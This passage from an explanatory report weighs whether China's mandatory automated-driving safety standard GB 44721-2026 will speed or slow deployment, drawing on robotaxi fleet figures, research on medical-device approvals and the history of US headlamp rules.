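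The largest group of driverless vehicles on Chinese streets probably falls outside the standard. Liu Junling cites an industry count of about 47,000 driverless delivery vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35,000 at the end of 2025. Many are small, slow carts outside the car and lorry categories the standard covers. The draft traffic law leaves such vehicles to separate rules.

### Will the standard speed deployment or hold it back?

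Supporters expect a single national rule to give companies enough certainty to invest. Gu told Xiao and Ge that the rule removes policy barriers to mass production. MLex's *China sets first mandatory safety standard for higher-level automated driving* (2026) describes stricter requirements for carmakers and their suppliers, but also says the rule could speed up commercialisation. Nobody can check these predictions before the first approvals under the new rule.

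The record so far supports the optimistic view more for L3 than for robotaxis. Robotaxi fleets grew quickly while China had no mandatory standard. Shenzhen's transport bureau counted just over 710 fully driverless permits issued nationwide by 2024, and less than two years later Pony AI alone had 2,768 cars. Permits and cars are different measures, and some of the cars are abroad, but the growth is still clear. Private L3 cars had no comparable local approval route in most of the country, and only two models won approval in the first two years of the national pilot.

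A national standard removes less uncertainty if nobody can predict how officials will interpret its undefined terms. Instead of dealing with different rules in ten cities, a company might depend on one ministry whose decisions it cannot foresee. Published explanations of the first approvals would help later applicants a great deal.

Research on medical devices supports parts of both arguments. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern studied the approval of high-risk devices in the United States. The first company to enter a new product category spent 34 per cent longer in the approval process, or about seven months more, than those that followed. Approval became faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. But small firms were less likely to go first, which fits the worry that an expensive and uncertain procedure favours large companies.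 The size of these effects may be different for cars in China.

A mandatory standard can also preserve an old design, as American headlamp rules did. They required separate main and dipped beams, which ruled out lamps that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. Toyota asked for a change in 2013, when such lamps were already on sale in Europe, but the regulator did not allow them until 2022.

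This risk is greater where GB 44721-2026 prescribes a means than where it describes a result, such as driving as safely as an attentive person. For example, the June draft calls for a dedicated control for switching the system on, which suits a button on a steering wheel but might exclude a safer design that a carmaker thinks of later. China will have a chance to correct such clauses when the UN rules are amended as planned, but a company with a better design would have to wait for the revision before selling the car.
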